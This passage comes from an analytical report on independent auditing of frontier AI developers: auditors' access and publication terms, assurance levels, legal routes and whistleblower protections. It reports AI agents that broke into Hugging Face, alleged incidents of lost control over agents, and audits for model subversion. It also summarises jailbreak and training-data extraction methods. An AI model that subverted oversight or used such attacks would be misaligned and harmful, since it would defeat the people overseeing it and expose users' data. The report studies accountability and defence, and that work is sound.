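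Under the terms of its assessment at OpenAI, METR will choose its own searches and experiments, which is stronger than rerunning OpenAI's tests. But the first phase covers only one training run, so even a thorough and favourable result wouldn't rule out misbehaviour in another.

Apollo Research has agreed with OpenAI on four written claims to assess, which is useful to a critic. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would refute that claim, while supporting it would take wide access to records of how OpenAI's staff use the models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot in ways that may prevent a definite answer. In that case, the accurate finding would be that Apollo couldn't tell, which a company's press office could easily present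 as "found no evidence of subversion".

Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning text, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. This clause is weak, but Transluce can show its effects by reporting what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

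Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors count an unjustified refusal to share evidence against the company. They take the idea from financial auditing, where an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Such a rule removes much of the benefit of withholding evidence, but it needs a fair way to decide which refusals are justified, since some requests would expose trade secrets or customers' data.

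Conversations with staff are the hardest kind of access to negotiate. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved.

A second rule covers what Apollo may publish from these conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could report this if it found separate evidence, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally attested that it was true. If OpenAI declined to do so, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

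The attestation rule is defensible, because one employee may be mistaken and a public report can do a lot of damage. It also makes OpenAI attest to facts that it might otherwise mention only informally. The approved list is harder to defend. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what an auditor has missed, and an employee who knows of an embarrassing problem is unlikely to raise it if the company has to know about the conversation in advance. An auditor could accept the attestation rule and still insist on private conversations, since a tip is useful even when nobody can quote it. Apollo could use the tip about the monitoring tool, for example, to work out which logs to request.

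### Staff, payment and compute

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but OpenAI could also use "confidentiality" to exclude someone who has criticised it in public. The auditor can discourage this by reporting how many people the developer turned down.

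Conflicts of interest can also arise when people change jobs. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who left OpenAI last year may end up judging their own work. To limit this, OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which are minimum gaps between working for a company and assessing it. Brundage and colleagues want these to apply both to evaluators who have left the company and to those who later join it. Because so few people are qualified, long gaps would leave some audits short of staff, so it may be necessary to rely partly on evaluators disclosing these ties.

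Transluce, like METR, is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover its compute, equipment and office space. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens.

Free compute compromises an auditor's independence less than a fee does, because it can't be used to pay salaries. It still creates dependence, since the auditor can't run the next assessment without it, and it lets the developer limit how thorough the check is by capping usage. A developer can give up most of that influence by committing the full amount at the start, with no right to reduce it after seeing early results.

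Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is commercial. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, about 24 times METR's 2025 budget. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations.

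### Who decides what the public reads

METR worked under four different sets of publication terms in 2026, twice with the same company.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could keep their non-public information out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* but had no right to approve the report itself. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. A participant could also leave the exercise without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether any other company started and withdrew.

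METR's terms for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June were weaker. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to protect confidentiality and would not affect conclusions about safety. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

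METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic didn't, and it made no redactions. It had announced METR's new access five days before the review came out, but METR had agreed to do the review under the old terms. Someone who knew only the announcement would have assumed that Anthropic had no veto.

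Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms let METR publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

A developer's veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose auditors finish ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and developers block two of those three. The unfavourable share falls from 30% of the completed reviews to 12.5% of the eight published. A reader who sees a favourable review can't know how many unfavourable ones were blocked. A veto can also matter when nobody uses it, because auditors may soften their wording in advance to avoid it, and no statement about redactions would reveal that.

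METR has published unwelcome findings with the developer's cooperation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an explanation of the differences. If it had published only the later version, readers wouldn't have known that the first argument fell short.

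A second disagreement became public in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to trigger action before the risk becomes serious, so Anthropic could be right that the current risk is low and still have failed to recognize that its models had crossed the threshold.

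OpenAI's pilots have different restrictions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, although OpenAI sees the report first and can "request" redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The wording doesn't specify what happens if Transluce refuses, and "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. The Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

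The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Examining such models is one of the main reasons to embed assessors with a developer, since outsiders can already test a released model with an ordinary account. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of an internal research model, so under Transluce's terms an assessor who had noticed warning signs in that model could have told OpenAI's board but not the public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding unreleased products from competitors, but it could do that and still let assessors describe the behaviour, provided they didn't identify the model or its capabilities.

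A developer can more easily justify delaying an auditor's findings than removing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. If an auditor finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers. A fixed deadline prevents the delay from becoming a permanent ban, and the auditor can usually publish the general conclusion straight away.

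### Disputes and retaliation

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact person. It can then appeal to senior managers and to the Safety and Security Committee, the part of the OpenAI Foundation's board meant to provide independent oversight. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including anything the public version omits.

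This is much better than arguing with the contact person alone. But the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed, and a month-long dispute would use up most of a six-week pilot. Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid escalation with independent mediation. An agreement could also allow the auditor to publish an account of the dispute after a set time.

Retaliation can be a lawsuit or the loss of funding, and the Forum asks for protection against both. The most likely form, though, is that the developer doesn't renew the agreement. A contract can't easily forbid this, because a company may have good reasons to choose another auditor. A longer agreement reduces the risk because the auditor can publish several reports before it needs renewal. Transluce, for example, may be writing critically about OpenAI while negotiating with it for better access, since its pilot ends around mid-January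 and the larger assessment should follow early in the year.

### What different levels of audit let a reader conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels combine access, time and independence, so an auditor can't reach a high level with only a few days' access to the model's weights. The table describes what a favourable report at each level would mean.

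| Level | Typical work | What a reader could conclude | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas checked | Problems in areas nobody sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
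| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has very probably not hidden a major training run or a serious safety gap | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and verified hardware | The company is keeping to its limits, even if it had the means and motive to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers never imagined |

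At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word about anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A court that suspects deliberate concealment should therefore give little weight to a clean audit at either level.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the sums in the Accenture deal.

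The paper has more than 40 authors, including people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from such a system. These people also know better than most what a short audit misses, and the limits they describe apply to their own employers' reports.

By these definitions, Transluce's pilot is roughly AAL-1, though it included some of the internal documents expected at AAL-2. Apollo's four months would fit AAL-2, but the restricted interviews make it harder to learn how the developer makes decisions in practice. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to a full AAL-2. None approaches AAL-3, which requires a multi-year engagement and payment from someone other than the audited company.

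### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. One of its four political commitments is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the Accord gives no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

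The pledges are voluntary, with no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor who sees one model and publishes nothing. OpenAI already presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, although at the end of the year Transluce will be only a few weeks into its work and Apollo will have months of work left.

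The deadlines still give outsiders something to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, who pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and whether the company can stop it from publishing. A refusal to answer would also be informative. But the Accord leaves the companies to police themselves, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's recent dismissals of employees show why that is dangerous.

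### Can an auditor whom the company chooses be independent?

Anthropic's choice of Accenture is the clearest case for saying no. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), and Anthropic will also fund the evaluation work directly. A damning report could lose Accenture a client and embarrass it in front of its own customers for relying on the product. The arrangement fails the Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the company. The Forum published that condition the day Anthropic announced the deal.

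Anthropic partly conceded the point in the announcement, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI may help it find problems that a research group would miss. Its reports could be useful, but nobody should treat a favourable one as independent confirmation.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR and Transluce can lose a project without losing income, and METR's unfavourable review in May shows that an invited auditor can contradict its host. But an organisation whose reputation rests on inside access still needs some developers to grant it, even if it never takes a fee. Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal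 is some evidence of independence, but it is still unusual for an assessor to review a company that might later buy it.

With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the auditors. An auditor who criticised Anthropic would have no reason to fear that Anthropic would cancel the next contract. Developers could still cut the funding together if they disliked the results, so their contributions would have to be binding for several years. Pooling also doesn't help if each company can still decide which auditors get access.

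Using several auditors helps if they check the same thing in different ways. Suppose each of two auditors would overlook a certain problem 30% of the time. Both will overlook it only 9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they use the same methods and fail on the same problems. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, although Apollo and METR both look for misbehaviour during training. Most of OpenAI's claims will get at most one outside check.

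Reporting to the board protects an auditor from managers who want to suppress a finding. Directors can delay a release or order a fix, which a public report can't do by itself. But directors are supposed to look after the organisation, and they may agree with its managers that a finding should stay private. Reporting to the board also makes an auditor's ties to directors a concern. If METR took a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's board, it would have to address the marriage between one of its lead investigators and a board member.

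Companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for those firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, an AI auditor that is too lenient with a client risks little beyond damage to its reputation.

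Auditors who rely on a developer's goodwill can therefore still have some independence, but that reliance affects how much weight to give their findings. When they report a serious problem, they are acting against their own interest, so the finding deserves extra credence. A favourable finding needs more support, and the most useful support is a public record of what the auditor asked for, what the developer refused and who could have stopped the report.

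## Contesting a claim without the developer's cooperation

Most groups that doubt a developer's safety evidence will never get the developer's agreement to test it. They can still compare its documents with its promises, test the product that customers use, experiment on models that anyone can download, and listen to employees. The table lists these routes in rough order of cost.

| Route | What it takes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
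|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A careful reader and a few days | A broken promise or a missing test | Whether the reported tests were sound |
| The public product | An account and a modest budget | A counterexample | How internal versions behave |
| Open-weight models | Rented computers and someone who can use them | That a type of safeguard can fail | Whether it fails in a closed model too |
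| Insiders | Lawyers, secure communications and an employee willing to risk a career | Facts the company hasn't published | Whether the insider saw the whole picture |

None of these methods can establish that a model is safe. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they learn about one only from the company, an employee or an accident.

### Checking documents against promises and the law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project had no special access to the model. It compared what OpenAI had done with what OpenAI's framework required.

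Nolan (2026) describes the watchdog's argument in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had placed in that category, but the company didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

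OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, although it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

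How much an outsider can check depends on which reading is right. Under the Midas Project's reading, an outsider can prove a breach by showing that a high-risk model lacks the safeguards. Under OpenAI's reading, the outsider must also show that a further condition was met, which only OpenAI has measured. The Midas Project tried to show this indirectly by pointing out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is suggestive, but a model can lead the rankings and still fall short of a threshold.

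The group's stronger argument was that OpenAI should have cleared up the ambiguity before the release. If a company can clarify a promise in the system card of the model the promise covers, it can choose the reading that suits that model. OpenAI also treated its own uncertainty inconsistently. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, but in that case it chose the answer that required less of the company.

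Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the caption of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law rather than SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint still made OpenAI explain its reading in public and admit that its wording was unclear.

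The same method sometimes works for a model that outsiders have never seen. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, compared the published account with OpenAI's framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model appeared to meet the "Critical" standard for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. The Midas Project read the framework the same way. Both could make this argument only because the incident had become public.

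Outsiders may be missing most such incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. If that is true, someone working from public documents could have known of at most about a third of the incidents. The two totals may rest on different definitions of losing control, so a critic should ask for the definition as well as the number.

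Criticising a large company can become expensive, even when the criticism relies on documents that cost little to read. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, asking about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Both groups denied any link to Musk and regarded the subpoenas as intimidation. A small group should have a lawyer in mind before it publishes. It should also keep dated copies of every framework it relies on, because companies revise them.

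### Testing the public product

A group that wants evidence about the model itself can start with an ordinary user account. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities tested whether ChatGPT would reveal its training data. It seemed to do so rarely in response to ordinary prompts. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions, the model began producing other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details.

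*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that about $200 of queries to ChatGPT extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. To confirm that the passages were copied, the team searched for them in a huge collection of web text. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. ChatGPT soon began to refuse such requests, but the team had warned that blocking the prompt would not stop the model from having memorised private text.

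In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had already posted to estimate how many were sexualised. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

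The second estimate is based on about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the images would add to that uncertainty. But even the lowest figure contradicts any claim that such images were rare accidents. X had started restricting the feature before CCDH published its count, so the count did not prompt the correction, but it gave regulators a measure of the scale that did not come from the company.

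This method works only if the outputs are public. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and a group that can't sample them has to write its own prompts.

### The legal risks of testing

A company may find it hard to tell a researcher trying to break its safeguards from a criminal doing the same, and many companies' terms of service forbid both from trying. The most likely penalty is losing the account, which can abruptly end a project. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, lost access to the image generator Midjourney several times while showing that it would reproduce stills from well-known films.

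Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over its research into hate speech, alleging among other things that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. A group with less money might have given up before the ruling.

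Outside testers in the United States may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and breaking a website's terms is now unlikely to be a crime by itself. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a test for racial bias or dangerous medical advice may not count as security research.

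Copyright law adds to the uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harms, but the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in 2024. One reason was its view that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201, a view that leaves the remedy largely to the companies.

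A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two such promises to researchers who follow their rules for disclosing problems. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter backing the idea.

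One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that the company wouldn't have to guess who was genuine and couldn't pick only friendly testers. Without outside vetting, a company could at least give reasons for a suspension and hear appeals. A safe harbour matters most for researchers whose findings would embarrass the company, but it gives them little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. A company's promise also can't protect a tester from prosecutors or copyright owners.

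Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting software flaws, published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's biological-weapons safeguards across many questions. But OpenAI required participants in its 2025 biology programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so their work may improve the safeguards, but a court or campaign group can't read it. Google's AI reward programme, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and pays mainly for conventional security flaws.

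Testers can reduce their risk by reading the terms of service first, logging every prompt, collecting only the personal data they need to prove their claim, and giving the company a fixed period to respond. Someone else should also repeat the key result from a separate account, in case the company closes the first one.

### Using open-weight models as a stand-in

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without an account that the developer could suspend. Once they download the model, they can run it on their own machines, inspect its activations and retrain it, although its licence may still impose conditions. METR needed no agreement to test the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and says it sometimes evaluates other models independently after their release.

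Outsiders can also use open models to find weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of small open models to search for strings of odd characters that, when added to harmful requests, made those models answer. The same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and other closed models, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

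The researchers told the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked the specific attack strings, but the search for them is automatic, so anyone could generate new ones. The research disproved the assumption that keeping a model's weights secret protects it from attacks that need weights.

The results also show how misleading a stand-in can be. The attack succeeded about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the main open models was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why its weaknesses carried over so well to OpenAI's models. Someone who had tested only the open model could not have predicted either figure. A failure in a stand-in is a good reason to try the same attack on the closed product, but until someone does, the developer can fairly reply that its own model is different.

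This kind of flaw is a problem for the person who finds it, because it may affect a dozen companies at once. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a solution based on how software engineers report security holes. The finder would fill in a standard report recording which system and version failed, how to reproduce the failure, and what harm it could cause. Companies would run disclosure programmes covering all kinds of flaws, with a safe harbour for those who use them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

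Such a centre would help small groups in particular, since they could file one report instead of negotiating with each company. It would also keep a dated record of each report outside the developer's control. If a company later claimed that nobody could have foreseen a failure, a regulator could check whether the company had received a warning. The centre would need to keep details of dangerous flaws secret until a fixed deadline.

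### Evidence from insiders

Employees can supply evidence that outside testing can't, such as the results of an unpublished test or how managers responded to a warning. Their evidence is most useful when others can check it. In May 2024 the news site Vox published OpenAI documents showing that the company had told departing staff they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI could hardly dispute the evidence because the documents were its own. Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from those terms.

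A general warning can attract more attention than a challenge to a specific safety claim, but prove less. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm in Washington over warnings from Anthropic insiders that week. The speaker of New York's City Council then asked Coxon to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such testimony can influence lawmakers, but someone contesting a particular safety claim needs a document, a date or the name of a test.

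Insiders have more legal protection now than in June 2024, when a group of them published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI's reply mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which are both inside the organisation that the employee may want to report.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that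 the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

These provisions do not protect an employee who takes the same concern to a journalist, a campaign group or a private auditor. A federal trade-secrets law allows employees to give secrets in confidence to a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, so a group approached by an insider should usually start by finding that person a lawyer. In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes public, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

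### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which the newspaper didn't name.

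OpenAI's public statements are less specific. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said the researchers had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not linked the dismissals to METR or published its evidence.

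The researchers answered with a four-page letter and separate posts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares these with the company's account. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave, orally and never in writing, was the way Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when Wang asked. Balesni believed that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

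The letter also denied that the three had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

Wang's and Korbak's cases are best treated as separate disputes, since Wang's, by Wang's own account, has nothing to do with METR. In Korbak's case both sides could be telling the truth, because someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still tell the auditor more than the employer has authorised. Checking whether that happened would require the messages to METR, the policy in force at the time and any instructions Korbak had received, all of which OpenAI presumably has. OpenAI may be staying silent partly because employers owe former staff privacy, but without that evidence nobody outside can assess its claim that the policies were clear.

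In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially in large part for sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months before. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relates Aschenbrenner's account, in which the company told him it would only have given him a warning if he hadn't written a memo about its security. The commentary's author had seen no denial. The two cases don't prove retaliation, since companies do have secrets to protect, but they suggest that employees who share documents with outside researchers, even with good intentions, give their employer a ready reason to dismiss them.

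The new whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 would probably not cover an OpenAI employee who told METR about a danger, however serious, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. The employee could gain protection by making the same report to a manager or the attorney general. An audit agreement could also name the staff who may speak to the auditor, list the subjects they may discuss, and require the company to give written reasons if it later disciplines them for speaking.

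The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. The work with METR did not end, as OpenAI announced a new pilot with it six weeks later. Narrower access is harder to rule out, given the limits on Apollo Research's conversations with staff. What happened to Korbak may also discourage other employees from approaching the assessors.

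## Using the law to obtain the developer's evidence

A developer can refuse an auditor's request and dismiss an employee who answers one without permission, but it can't so easily refuse a legal requirement or a court order. Statutes set out in advance what every developer must disclose, mostly in summary form. Lawsuits come later and cover one dispute at a time, but they can force a developer to hand over test logs, internal messages and the software itself.

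### What three statutes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law requires only a description of that approach, so a company could apparently comply while planning very little outside testing. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

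California receives some evidence that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law doesn't cover these documents, and the public will get only a yearly report of anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

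The ban on false statements may be the most useful provision for a critic. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A critic who can show that part of a safety claim is false can send the attorney general evidence of a possible violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the redacted material for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

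The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic earned every eight minutes between July and September 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

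The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies much of SB 53 but is stricter in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and it can add reporting requirements without a new law. Large developers pay the office's costs and must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing the statement as $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

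The EU AI Act goes much further, because it lets a regulator test the model. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information isn't enough or to investigate a "systemic risk", one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

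Independent scientists can help start this process through the Act's scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. Companies that build products on a model have a right to file a complaint about its developer. A campaign group has no equivalent power to trigger an evaluation, but it can publish its evidence and send it to the panel.

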